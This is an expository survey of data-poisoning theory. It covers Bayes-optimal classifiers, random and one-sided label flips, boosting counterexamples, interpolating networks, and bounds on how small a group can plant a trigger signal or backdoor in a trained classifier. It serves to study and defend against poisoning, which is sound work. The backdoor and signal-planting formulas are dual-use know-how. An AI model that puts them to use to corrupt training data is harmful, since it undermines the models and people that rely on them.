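# Bayes-optimal classifiers in the theory of data poisoning, and which conclusions hold for real training algorithms

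## The Bayes-optimal classifier and what poisoning does to it

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. Most of the theory concerns supervised classification, in which a program learns to assign labels from labeled examples. A spam filter, for example, is trained on emails that people have marked "spam" or "not spam". The training algorithm uses these emails to produce a classifier, a rule that gives each new email one of the two labels. Because some of the training emails come from strangers, an attacker can write emails that make the classifier mislabel new ones.

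A taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Spam filters were also among the earliest targets. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues then showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. Their attack emails were spam padded with long runs of words from ordinary correspondence, and after training on them the filter blocked legitimate mail.

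Much of the theory analyses the Bayes-optimal classifier rather than a particular program such as SpamBayes. This ideal learner is defined using the full distribution of the training data, including the poison, and predicts as well as that distribution allows.

### Kinds of poisoning

Some names for poisoning describe the poisoner's aim. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, degrades the model on all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning makes the model give a label the poisoner chose when a pattern, called the trigger, is added to an input. The backdoor is this learned behaviour, which appears only on inputs with the trigger. In BadNets, the first such attack (2017), the attackers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then gave that class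 to any image with the patch. A backdoored model can keep its accuracy on clean test data, as *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) points out, so ordinary testing may miss the attack.

Other names describe how the poisoning is done. In label flipping, the poisoner changes the labels but not the inputs. In clean-label poisoning, the poisoner controls the inputs but someone else labels them, as when attackers submit files to a malware database and antivirus software supplies the labels.

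Researchers mostly study label flipping as an indiscriminate attack, but it can serve other aims. According to NIST, indiscriminate damage may require flipping labels in a large percentage of the training set, whereas several mislabelled examples are enough to attack a few chosen inputs. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate significantly lowered a filter's detection accuracy. The two statements are compatible, because the number of labels that must be flipped depends on which messages the poisoner relabels and on the learning algorithm.

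### The most probable label

Let P be a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and a label y. The Bayes-optimal classifier gives each input its most probable label under P:

f(x) = the label y with the largest P(y | x).

No rule has a lower error rate on P than the Bayes-optimal classifier. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) introduces the idea with an example that predicts a sea snail's sex from the number of rings on its shell. For each number of rings, the rule predicts whichever sex has the higher count, which gives "male" for up to eight rings and "female" for nine or more.

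The proof that this is optimal is short. A classifier's error rate is a sum over inputs, in which each input contributes its probability times the chance that the classifier's label for it is wrong:

error(f) = Σ P(x) · [1 − P(f(x) | x)].

The label f assigns to an input affects only that input's term in the sum. The total is therefore minimized by choosing the best label for each input separately, which is the most probable label for that input. This argument requires only that f can be any function.

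A Bayes-optimal classifier can still make many mistakes. The snail rule does, because the two sexes have similar ring counts. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) compares predicting the label of a single input with two possible labels to guessing the toss of a biased coin. If the coin lands on 1 with probability p, the best guess is the more likely side, and that guess is wrong with probability p or 1−p, whichever is smaller. A learner that has only a sample of clean tosses can get arbitrarily close to that error by collecting more of them.

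Computing the Bayes-optimal classifier exactly requires data on the entire population. Theorists avoid this problem with a population-level analysis, which assumes the learner knows the distribution itself, as if it had unlimited data.

### When poison changes the optimal label

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, write the distribution that the learner receives as a mixture:

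P = αP* + (1−α)P₀.

Here P₀ is the clean distribution, and its label probabilities are the ground truth. P* is the distribution of the poisoned examples, and the poisoned share α is the fraction of training examples that are poisoned. The poisoners in their paper are a collective of platform users rather than criminals, for instance freelancers who alter their own resumes to steer a firm's model. The paper describes its results as technically close to work on data poisoning.

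*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same mixture for backdoors. The attacker poisons each training example with a fixed probability, shifting its input by the trigger and giving it the target label. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) specifies the mixture further, with one bell-shaped cluster of inputs for each of two clean classes and a third cluster for the poison.

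Because the optimal classifier works input by input, the effect of poison on it is easy to derive. Take an input x whose optimal label under the clean distribution is "old", and let every poisoned example carry the label "new". In the mixture, the probability of x together with "old" is (1−α)P₀(x, old). The probability of x together with "new" is αP*(x) + (1−α)P₀(x, new). The optimal label flips when the latter is larger, that is, when

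αP*(x) > (1−α) · [P₀(x, old) − P₀(x, new)].

The left side is the poisoned mass at x, and the right side is the old label's lead over the new label in the clean data. If x never has the new label in the clean data, that lead is the whole clean mass at x, and the poisoned mass must exceed it. The condition is the same with more than two labels, because the poison adds mass only to the new label and no other label had more clean mass at x than the old one.

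Suppose a filter looks only at whether an email contains the word "invoice", and 10 clean emails contain it, all marked "not spam". If a poisoner adds 20 emails with the word, marked "spam", then 20 of the 30 emails with the word are marked "spam", and the optimal label flips. Adding only 5 doesn't change the label, since 5 of 15 is a minority, and adding 10 produces a tie. If the clean emails had been split, with 7 marked "not spam" and 3 marked "spam", 5 poisoned emails would have been enough to flip the label, by 8 to 7.

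Whether the label flips does not depend on the size of the rest of the training set. If there are 10,000 clean emails in all, the 20 poisoned ones are a share α of about 0.2%, and they flip the label because they all sit where there are few clean emails. Since the optimal classifier follows the local majority, indiscriminate poisoning takes many poisoned examples, because the poisoner has to change the majority label at a great many inputs.

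If no clean email contains the word, the right side of the condition is zero and any positive share of poison decides the label. (The poison sets this label rather than flipping it, because the clean data doesn't determine a label at those inputs.) Backdoor triggers rely on this, and Hardt and colleagues' theorem on planted signals uses it to bound how large the poisoned share has to be. At an input where the poisoner puts nothing, the left side is zero and the optimal label stays the same for any α below 1. A Bayes-optimal classifier with a backdoor is therefore still optimal on clean data, provided that the triggered inputs never occur there.

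### Why theorists use the ideal, and what it leaves out

Assuming optimality is attractive mainly because the flipping condition then contains no learning rate, network architecture or number of training steps. A theorist needs no model of the training algorithm, which may be secret for a commercial system, and gets closed-form formulas in a few quantities, such as α and the clean probability of the triggered inputs. Another reason comes from economic theory, which treats firms as competent optimisers. Hardt and colleagues likewise begin with an "optimal firm" that knows the whole distribution, and a poisoner who can steer such a firm does not depend on its mistakes.

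In *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) object that classifiers "seldom behave like Bayes classifiers".

A population-level analysis of a backdoor assumes unlimited data, so P* covers every clean input with the trigger added, and the optimal classifier has a label for each of them. Real training sets are finite. A poisoner who sends 20 real emails covers 20 inputs. Whether the filter gives the chosen label to the next email with the trigger depends on how the algorithm generalises, and the flipping condition has no term for that. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) is somewhat closer to practice, because its platform picks a classifier from the frequencies in an actual training set, with an allowance for whatever the classifier does beyond counting.

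Real models also come from a limited class of functions. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) calls the input-by-input Bayes rule the "perfectly rational" predictor, and adds that a program may be unable to represent it. If it can't, the proof of optimality no longer applies, because the program cannot choose the label at one input without affecting others.

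SpamBayes shows how much this can matter. An attack email stuffed with ordinary words is unlikely to match any real email word for word. For an optimal classifier that treats each whole email as a separate input, the poisoned mass at every legitimate email would then be zero, and the attack would have no effect. SpamBayes scores words one at a time (the "Bayes" in its name refers to that calculation, not to Bayes-optimality). Because the attack emails shared many words with legitimate mail, an analysis of the optimal classifier badly understates the damage that poisoning 1% of the data can do to SpamBayes.

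Models are usually trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means minimising average loss over the training examples. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model in small steps computed from a few examples at a time. Many functions may fit the same data, and a training algorithm's inductive bias is its tendency to produce some of them rather than others. Gradient descent tends to produce simple ones. Engineers often stop training early, before the model has learned all the patterns in the data. Some training methods give more weight to examples the model gets wrong, so if 1% of the examples are poisoned, they may have more or less than 1% of the influence on training.

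These departures can favour either the firm or the group trying to influence its model. Hardt and colleagues trained a language model to tag resumes with skills and found that planted signals succeeded less often when the model made fewer training passes through the data. But Ben-Dov and colleagues found that a group which knows the algorithm's preference for simple features can do better than the optimal-classifier bound guarantees. Results about the optimal classifier therefore give neither the worst case nor the best case for the firm.

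### Four assumptions about the learner

Results on poisoning differ in how much they assume about the trained classifier. The strongest assumption is that it is Bayes-optimal.

- Exact optimality: the classifier gives every input its most probable label under the poisoned mixture.
- Near-optimality: the classifier is ε-suboptimal, which means that it would be Bayes-optimal if the label probabilities were different by at most ε.
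- Small average error: the classifier has low excess risk, which is how much worse it does than the Bayes-optimal classifier on the same distribution.
- A named algorithm on a finite sample: the researcher fixes the training procedure and the number of examples, and works out or measures what the resulting classifier does.

Near-optimality has two definitions. Both use total variation distance to measure the change to a distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. Hardt and colleagues allow a change of up to ε at each input separately. Ben-Dov and colleagues restate the limit so that it applies to the distribution as a whole, which means the entire change may fall on a few rare inputs. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), for example, still uses the input-by-input definition, in a setting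 where several groups plant signals at once.

If triggered inputs make up only a tiny share α of the mixture, a classifier can get all of them wrong and still satisfy the assumption of small average error. Wang and colleagues distinguish the model learned from n examples from the ideal label probabilities throughout, and they bound the model's average loss separately on clean and triggered inputs.

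Some papers analyse more than one kind of learner. Hardt and colleagues consider an optimal firm, then one that minimises average loss within a fixed family of models, and then one that runs gradient descent. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) specifies its models from the start and studies backdoors created by a single poisoned example, but its bounds on clean performance still compare the trained model with the Bayes-optimal one.

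## Random label flips: an unchanged optimum and learners that fail

The simplest way to corrupt a training set is to flip labels at random. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, and someone reverses each training label with probability r, regardless of the input. Careless annotators produce something close to this, as would a poisoner who didn't choose targets. In the mixture notation, P* is the clean distribution with every label reversed, and α equals r. As long as r is below one half, the flips don't change the Bayes-optimal classifier. Yet some widely used training methods do no better than random guessing when trained on such data, even with an unlimited amount of it.

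### Why the optimal label stays the same

Let p be the clean probability that an input x has label 1. After the flips, x can carry label 1 in two ways. Either its clean label was 1 and stayed, which has probability p(1−r), or its clean label was 0 and flipped, which has probability (1−p)r. Adding the two gives

noisy probability of label 1 = p(1−r) + (1−p)r = (1−2r)p + r.

Subtracting one half from both sides turns this into

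noisy probability − 1/2 = (1−2r)(p − 1/2).

The factor 1−2r is positive, so the noisy probability lies on the same side of one half as p, and the optimal label cannot change. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.3, the noisy probability is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.62, so label 1 is still the more likely label.

In the spam example, 20 well-placed emails in a set of about 10,000 were enough to change an optimal label. Flipping labels at random at a rate of 40% changes no optimal label, because it shrinks every majority by the same factor and reverses none.

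The same holds with more than two labels if a flipped label is equally likely to become any of the others. With K labels, the optimum then stays the same at any flip rate below 1 − 1/K, which is 90% for ten labels. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) uses this condition. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the general rule that the clean and noisy distributions have the same optimal classifiers exactly when the noise does not change the most probable label at any input.

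What the flips do change is how much data it takes to see the majority. Consider a learner that simply counts labels at one input, where the clean label is always 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays by chance, the count gives the right answer with probability at least 1−δ once the learner has

n = 2 ln(1/δ) / (1−2r)²

labels for that input. For 99% reliability this comes to 58 labels at r = 0.3, about 920 at r = 0.45 and about 23,000 at r = 0.49. A population-level analysis hides this cost, since it treats a lead of 51 to 49 as just as good as a lead of 100 to 0.

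### One-sided flips

The optimum is safe only because the flips go both ways. Suppose instead that a hostile annotator marks some legitimate email as spam (label 1) but never marks spam as legitimate. Label 1 keeps all its clean probability and gains a share r of the rest:

noisy probability of label 1 = p + (1−p)r = (1−r)p + r.

The noisy probability is above one half whenever p is above (1/2 − r)/(1 − r). For r = 0.3, that threshold is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, down from 0.5. An email with a 40% chance of being spam now has a noisy probability of 0.58, so the optimal filter blocks it. The filter's decision changes only for ambiguous emails, those with p between 0.29 and 0.5. If p is always 0 or 1 in the clean data, one-sided flips at a rate below one half also leave the optimum unchanged.

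*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) gives one formula for both cases. If 0s flip at rate a and 1s at rate b, the noisy label is 1 with probability (1−a−b)p + a, where p is the probability that the clean label is 1.

Anyone who knows the two rates can undo the shift. In the example above, an input with p = 0.5 has a noisy probability of 0.65, so a filter that blocks only above 0.65 makes the same decisions as the clean optimum. The rates are usually unknown, and *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) proposes estimating them from a small audited data set and the noisy probabilities from the large unaudited one. It assigns corrected labels only to inputs well away from the shifted threshold. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues, 2013) instead puts the correction into the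 loss function by weighting the two classes differently. Its methods kept over 88% accuracy on synthetic data with 40% of the labels corrupted.

### Three points that defeat a weighted vote

A Bayes-optimal learner does not need those corrections for symmetric flips. A well-known counterexample concerns boosting, a family of training methods that combine many weak rules into one weighted vote, of which AdaBoost is the best known.

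In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2009) studied boosters that choose their weights by minimising a convex penalty on the margin. The margin is the vote's total score times the label (+1 or −1), so it is positive when the vote is right and large when it is right and lopsided. The penalty shrinks towards zero as the margin grows and, because it is convex, keeps rising at least in proportion to the size of a mistake. AdaBoost's exponential penalty and the logistic loss both fit this description.

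Their data set has two features and four examples, all labelled +1:

- one "large margin" example at (1, 0)
- two identical "penalizers" at (γ, −γ)
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ).

Here γ is a positive number below 1/6. The vote gives the features weights w₁ and w₂ and predicts +1 if the weighted sum is positive. Putting all the weight on the first feature classifies all four examples correctly. If each label is flipped with probability r, where r is between 0 and one half, the most probable label at every point is still +1. But Long and Servedio proved that for every convex penalty of this kind and every such r, some value of γ makes the best-fitting weights misclassify both penalizers, giving an error rate of one half on the clean data.

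With the logistic loss, r = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a learner that could choose each point's score separately would minimize the loss by setting every score to ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, and every prediction would be correct. But the learner has only two weights. To give the three small examples a score of 2.2 using the first feature alone, it needs w₁ = 44. The large-margin example then also has a score of 44, and each of its flipped copies has a loss of about 44. Flipped copies make up a tenth of that example's appearances, so their loss is enough to rule out such a large weight.

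With w₁ kept small, increasing w₂ is a more effective way to reduce the loss, because each unit of w₂ raises the puller's score by 5γ and lowers each penalizer's by only γ. The loss is lowest at w₁ ≈ 2.92 and w₂ ≈ 3.54. The large-margin example then scores 2.92, the puller 1.03 and the penalizers −0.03, so the penalizers are narrowly misclassified.

The learner fails because it can't set each label separately, as the proof of Bayes-optimality assumes it can. A shortage of data isn't the cause, since the learner finds the exact minimum over the full noisy distribution, as in a population-level analysis. Stopping the training early doesn't help, because in a rotated version of the example the booster reaches the bad solution in its first round. Long and Servedio showed, with a slightly different data set, that fixing a cap on the total weight in advance also fails.

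They also ran real boosters on larger data sets similar to the example. Each of the 100 data sets had 4,000 examples with 21 binary features, and a simple majority vote of the features matched every clean label. They flipped 10% of the labels and trained each booster for 100 rounds. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. The majority vote would have had an error of about 10% on the noisy labels and zero on the clean ones.

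### The loss function or the model

Many later papers attributed the failure to the convex penalty. One remedy was to use a non-convex penalty, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reported experiments in support of BrownBoost, a booster that does so. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) presented a convex loss that also avoids the failure in the counterexample. This "unhinged" loss is 1 minus the margin, which is the hinge loss of support vector machines (a standard kind of linear classifier) without its floor at zero.

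The trick is that a score v costs 1−v if the label is +1 and 1+v if it is −1, which always adds up to 2. For any loss where this sum is a constant C, random flips change the expected loss of every model in the same way:

expected noisy loss = (1−2r) × expected clean loss + rC.

The model with the lowest clean loss therefore also has the lowest noisy loss, no matter how restricted the class of models is. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that, up to scaling and shifts, no other convex loss has this property.

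Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson drew 800 training examples from Long and Servedio's three points, with γ = 1/2, and repeated the experiment 125 times. With 10% of labels flipped, the average error was 15% for the hinge loss and zero for the unhinged loss. With 40% flipped, the figures were 42% and zero. With 49% flipped, the unhinged loss had an average error of 34%. The theorem still holds at that rate, but 800 examples are too few. If labels are counted as +1 or −1, the expected average label is only 0.02, while the average over 800 labels varies by about 0.035 through chance.

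A learner can also be robust to flips and still inaccurate, because robustness only means that it does as well as it would have done without them. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, responded with another three-point data set, again all positive and easy for a linear rule, on which minimising the unhinged loss gives an error of one half even without flips. Increasing the margin on a correctly classified example reduces this loss as much as the same increase on a misclassified one, so two distant points fix the direction of the rule and a nearby point with half the data ends up on the wrong side. In van Rooyen and colleagues' own experiments, the unhinged loss did poorly, though less severely, on one of four public data sets, with an error of 19% on clean labels against 5% for the hinge loss.

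*Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* points out that losses with the constant-sum property are also hard to optimise when training deep networks, and proposes losses that satisfy the property only approximately.

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) traced the failure to the linear model instead. It tested a boosting algorithm that can build linear votes, decision trees or nearest-neighbour rules while minimising the same convex losses. On Long and Servedio's noisy data, the linear votes fell to 50% accuracy once γ was small enough, while the trees and nearest-neighbour rules made Bayes-optimal predictions every time, with all four losses tested.

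This experiment is less telling than it looks. All the examples are positive, so a tree succeeds before its first split, by predicting +1 everywhere. A linear vote could do that too if it had a constant term, and van Rooyen and colleagues note that the counterexample works only without one. (A constant would not rescue the boosters in the 21-feature experiments, where the two labels are equally common and the positive examples mirror the negative ones.)

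Mansour and colleagues' argument about trees in general is stronger. A tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts from the label frequencies in each. If a leaf has a clean share p of positive examples, flips at rate r change that share to (1−2r)p + r, the same formula as for a single input. Each leaf keeps its prediction under any symmetric loss, one that treats the two labels alike. Long and Servedio had themselves noted that some boosters that build branching programs, which are relatives of decision trees, provably tolerate random flips at any rate below one half.

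The idealised conclusion therefore holds for learners that can set the label of each region separately, even if they minimise a convex loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved this for an unrestricted class of functions, with the hinge loss, the logistic loss and every other loss whose minimum gives the optimal label. Mansour and colleagues assume that the learner trains on the whole domain, but with a finite sample, every region needs enough examples to show its majority label. By the earlier bound, that is 58 examples at a flip rate of 30%, if the clean labels in the region all agree.

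### Learners that fit every training label

Unlike a linear vote, large neural networks are flexible enough to fit every training label, including the flipped ones, and many do. A learner that does this interpolates the data. It cannot match the Bayes-optimal classifier, because it gives the wrong answer at every input with a flipped label.

How much this matters depends on what the learner predicts between training points. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training example copies a flipped label with probability r, so if the clean labels are unambiguous, its error against them stays near r however much data it has. Mansour and colleagues' nearest-neighbour rule avoids this because their data contains many copies of each input, and tied neighbours vote. Other interpolating learners confine the effect of each wrong label to a tiny region around its training point and have almost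 no extra test error, which is known as benign overfitting.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, showed that even these learners pay a price. They measure adversarial risk, the probability that a random test input has a misclassified point within some small distance ρ. Suppose N balls of radius ρ/2 are enough to cover all possible inputs. If the number of training examples is at least

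(8N/r) · ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1−δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4. The proof picks out balls that together hold a large part of the data, each with a fair amount of a single class. With enough examples, each of these balls contains at least one flipped label. The classifier reproduces that label, and every other input in the ball is then within ρ of a mistake. The Bayes-optimal classifier for the same noisy data makes no such mistakes, since the clean labels in this setting are unambiguous.

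The number of examples the theorem requires, N, grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Paleka and Sanyal put the requirement at more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples for ρ = 0.2, yet earlier experiments had found the effect with 50,000. The bound can't be improved much in general, since Paleka and Sanyal also built a case in which a classifier fits exponentially many noisy examples and remains robust. They hypothesize that the effect in real networks depends on the data distribution and on inductive bias. Networks may not isolate a flipped label as tightly as they could, so the mistake spreads to nearby inputs. They conjecture that far fewer examples would guarantee the vulnerability in networks with a single hidden layer.

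A poisoner who wants to raise adversarial risk gains surprisingly little by choosing which labels to flip. Paleka and Sanyal proved that random flips cause at least half the adversarial risk of the worst possible choice, provided that the random flipper gets twice the distance ρ and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor. The effect on the optimal classifier, by contrast, depends on which labels are flipped.

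They compared random flips with human mistakes by training networks to fit every label of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. Human annotators had mislabelled about 9% of the CIFAR-10 images and about 40% of the CIFAR-100 images. Random errors at the same rates made the networks more vulnerable than the human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the human labels was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels. The annotators had mostly mislabelled unusual images, which have few others near them.

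*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Llama language models that were given many labelled examples in their prompts instead of being trained on them. Labels that a model had generated itself always worked substantially better than randomly corrupted labels of equal accuracy.

An analysis of the optimal classifier would rank these errors in the opposite order, because random flips do not change the optimum, while systematic errors can change the majority label wherever they cluster. The error rate of a data set is therefore a poor predictor of the damage unless one also knows whether the learner averages over labels or reproduces them.

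### Recent results on large networks

"Tempered" overfitting is a middle case between the nearest-neighbour rule and benign overfitting, in which more data lowers the error only to a floor above the optimum. *Deep lifts* (2026) notes that interpolating learners typically behave this way in experiments on noisy data, and gives a theoretical upper bound on the error with the same shape. The bound applies to networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data, in a regression task where an adversary shifts some of the numerical labels by a limited amount. It levels off at a value proportional to the share of corrupted labels and to the width of the network, though a particular network may do better. The adversary can also choose which labels to corrupt, so part of the floor may come from a shifted optimum rather than from fitting noise.

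Flipped labels may have little effect on the hidden layers of a large network. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) compared identical networks trained with and without label noise by testing how well the hidden representation of one predicts that of the other. In networks with far more parameters than the data requires, the two representations were nearly interchangeable. In small networks that could not fit all the training data, a little noise made the representations slightly more informative and, on MNIST, lowered the test error.

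Much less is known about the first and largest stage of training a language model, which uses text from the web. According to *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026), methods for making that stage robust to noise remain underexplored and lack established baselines. In its experiments, first training the model briefly on artificial sequences improved tolerance to several kinds of corrupted text. Corrupted text changes the inputs as well as the words to be predicted, so the formula for flipped labels does not cover it.

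## Planting a signal: how small a group can steer an optimal classifier

Random label flips leave the optimal classifier unchanged because they are spread over all inputs in proportion to the clean data. A group can steer the classifier with far fewer altered examples if it puts them all on a pattern that hardly anyone else uses. Hardt and colleagues calculated how many it needs, then tried the strategy on a real language model.

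Suppose some freelancers on a platform agree to insert an unusual symbol throughout their resumes and list the skill "database administrator". If the platform's classifier learns the association, it will predict that skill for anyone who later adds the symbol.

### The model

Each person contributes one example, with input x and label y. A share α of the people join the group. The group chooses a target label y* and a transformation g that adds the pattern to any input. Each member then replaces (x, y) with (g(x), y*), and P* is the distribution of these altered pairs.

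The group's success is the probability that a fresh clean input gets the target label once someone adds the pattern:

S(α) = Pr[f(g(x)) = y*], with x drawn from the clean distribution P₀.

It depends on two properties of the clean data. The signal probability ξ is the chance that a clean example already carries the pattern and so lies in the signal set. The label gap Δ is the largest difference, over all inputs in the signal set, between the clean probability of the most probable label and that of y*. It is zero if y* is already the most probable label throughout the signal set, and one if some input there always has the same other label.

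Formally, this is backdoor poisoning. The pattern is a trigger, y* is the attacker's target class, and the members alter resumes as the BadNets attackers altered images. Hardt and colleagues nevertheless call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because the members edit their own data and have legitimate interests different from the firm's. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, add that the usual talk of attackers and defenders presumes the system is worth defending. The bounds hold regardless of the group's motives. One practical difference is that backdoor attackers usually want the model to stay accurate on clean inputs, which S(α) doesn't measure.

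The model also assumes that the members are a random sample of the population, which may not be true of real campaigns. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* gives the example of a group lobbying against SUVs, which would probably have little data on SUVs to contribute.

### The bound for an exactly optimal classifier

If the platform deploys the Bayes-optimal classifier for the mixture, then

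S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1−α)/α) · Δξ.

By the flipping condition, the classifier predicts y* at an input x in the signal set whenever αP*(x) is larger than the strongest label's clean lead over y*. That lead is (1−α)P₀(x)Δₓ, where Δₓ is the label gap at that one input. Dividing the lead by αP*(x) turns the condition into t(x) < 1, where

t(x) = ((1−α)/α) · (P₀(x)/P*(x)) · Δₓ.

Drawing a clean input and adding the pattern produces the same distribution as drawing from P*, so S(α) is at least the probability, under P*, that t(x) is below 1.

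That probability is at least 1 minus the average of t(x). It equals the average of a score that is 1 when t(x) is below 1 and 0 otherwise. Since t(x) is never negative, the score is never less than 1 − t(x), and the same holds for the averages.

The average of t(x) under P* is the sum of P*(x)t(x) over the signal set. The factor P*(x) cancels, which leaves (1−α)/α times the sum of P₀(x)Δₓ. Each Δₓ is at most Δ, and the clean probabilities P₀(x) add up to ξ, so the average is at most ((1−α)/α)Δξ, which gives the bound.

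If α = 0.01, ξ = 0.001 and Δ = 1, then (1−α)/α is 99 and the bound is 1 − 0.099, or about 0.90. On a platform with 100,000 users, these values correspond to 1,000 members and 99 outsiders who happen to use the same pattern with a different label.

The 99 outsiders can reduce the 1,000 members' success by a tenth only if they are badly placed for the group. Suppose all 99 outsiders fall on a few inputs that receive just 99 of the members' examples. The labels tie there, and an optimal classifier may break the tie against the group, so the group loses exactly 9.9% of the cases. If the outsiders are spread over the signal set in the same way as the members, poisoned examples outnumber clean ones by about ten to one at every input, and the group always succeeds. In that case, a share of about 0.1% would have been enough.

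*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* gets tighter bounds by tracking each input separately instead of averaging. When the signal set is finite, the success these bounds guarantee rises in steps as the group grows, because the classifier's prediction for each input flips at its own threshold group size.

Solving the original bound for α gives the group size that guarantees a success rate S:

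α = Δξ / (1 − S + Δξ).

For 90% success with Δ = 1, the group needs about 9% of the data if 1% of clean examples carry the pattern, about 1% if one in a thousand do, and about 0.1% if one in ten thousand do.

### Near-optimal classifiers

If the firm's classifier is only ε-suboptimal at each input, a bare majority for y* is no longer enough, because the classifier might act on slightly different probabilities. The corrected version of the theorem, which Hardt and colleagues published in 2024, replaces Δ in the bound with

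((1−ε)Δ + ε) / (1−2ε).

(The 2023 version went wrong by measuring ε over the whole distribution, so that all of the error could fall on the signal set.)

The new term comes from requiring y* to lead every other label by more than ε/(1−ε) at each input. In terms of mass, the lead must exceed ε/(1−ε) times everything at that input, poisoned and clean. Collecting the poisoned mass on one side gives the condition

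α(1−2ε)P*(x) > (1−α) · [(1−ε)Δₓ + ε] · P₀(x),

and the rest of the proof goes through as before.

With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.2, the replacement term is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the bound in the worked example falls from 0.90 to about 0.83. The share of examples at an input that must carry y* for the classifier to predict it rises from more than 50%, for an exactly optimal classifier, to more than 62.5%.

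Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* that the required lead is slightly too small for the definition the theorem uses. A lead of ε/(1−ε) is enough if the change replaces a share ε of the distribution, which they call contamination. But the theorem's definition uses total variation distance, and a distance of ε also allows moving that much probability from one label to another, which reduces the lead by 2ε. For example, with ε = 0.2, moving 0.2 turns a split of 65% to 35% into 45% to 55%. The label flips even though the original lead of 0.30 exceeded ε/(1−ε), which is 0.25.

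Battiloro and colleagues therefore use a required lead of 2ε for total variation. With this change, (Δ + 2ε)/(1−2ε) replaces Δ in the proof above, and the guarantee in the worked example becomes about 0.77. The main conclusion is still that a small group can steer even a classifier that is some way from optimal when the pattern is rare, provided ε is below one half and applies at each input separately.

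### When members cannot change labels

Often the platform assigns the labels, or members cannot change them. In the text-only version of the strategy, which is a form of clean-label poisoning, members who already have the label y* add the pattern and everyone else leaves their data unchanged.

Its success depends on a further quantity, p, the smallest clean probability of y* at any input. For an exactly optimal classifier, Hardt and colleagues prove that

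S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1−p)/(pα)) · ξ.

The reasoning is similar. At any point in the signal set, at least a share p of the members whose inputs would land there have the right label and add the pattern, so the group's effective size is at least pα. The competing labels make up at most a share 1−p of the clean mass there.

With α = 0.01 and ξ = 0.001, the guarantee is 0.90 if p is 0.5 but only 0.10 if p is 0.1. When p is 0.1, the group would need 9% of the data to raise the guarantee to 0.90. A single kind of resume that never has the target label makes p zero and the bound useless. Hardt and colleagues suggest leaving out such inputs, if they are rare, and accepting a small loss in the bound.

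*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* recommends a stronger strategy, in which members with other labels move their inputs out of the signal set, so that the group never contributes an example that pairs the pattern with the wrong label. A small group gains little from this, since a random 1% of the population accounts for only about 1% of the competing examples.

### Erasing a signal

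A group may also want the classifier to ignore some feature of the input. Video creators, for example, might not want a video's length to affect its ranking. In this case, g removes that information from the input, for instance by setting the length to a fixed value, and success is the probability that f(x) = f(g(x)). Each member keeps the input x but changes its label to the most probable label given g(x).

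The key parameter is τ, which measures how much the erased information matters. At each input, take the largest difference that removing the information makes to the probability of any label. τ is the average of these differences over the clean data. The bound for an exactly optimal classifier is

S(α) ≥ 1 − (2(1−α)/α) · τ.

The factor of 2 appears because the removal can raise one label's probability by that difference and lower another's by the same amount. Rarity no longer helps the group, because the group has to change predictions across the whole population. If τ is 0.01, the group needs about 17% of the data for a 90% guarantee.

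Erasure is also much more sensitive to an imperfect classifier. An ε-suboptimal classifier lowers the bound by a further ε/((1−ε)α), so for a group of 1%, an ε of 0.01 removes the guarantee entirely. In the planting example, an ε of 0.2 lowered the bound by only about seven percentage points. Erasure is more sensitive because an erasing group supplies only a share α of the examples at each input, while a planting group supplies most of the examples in the signal set.

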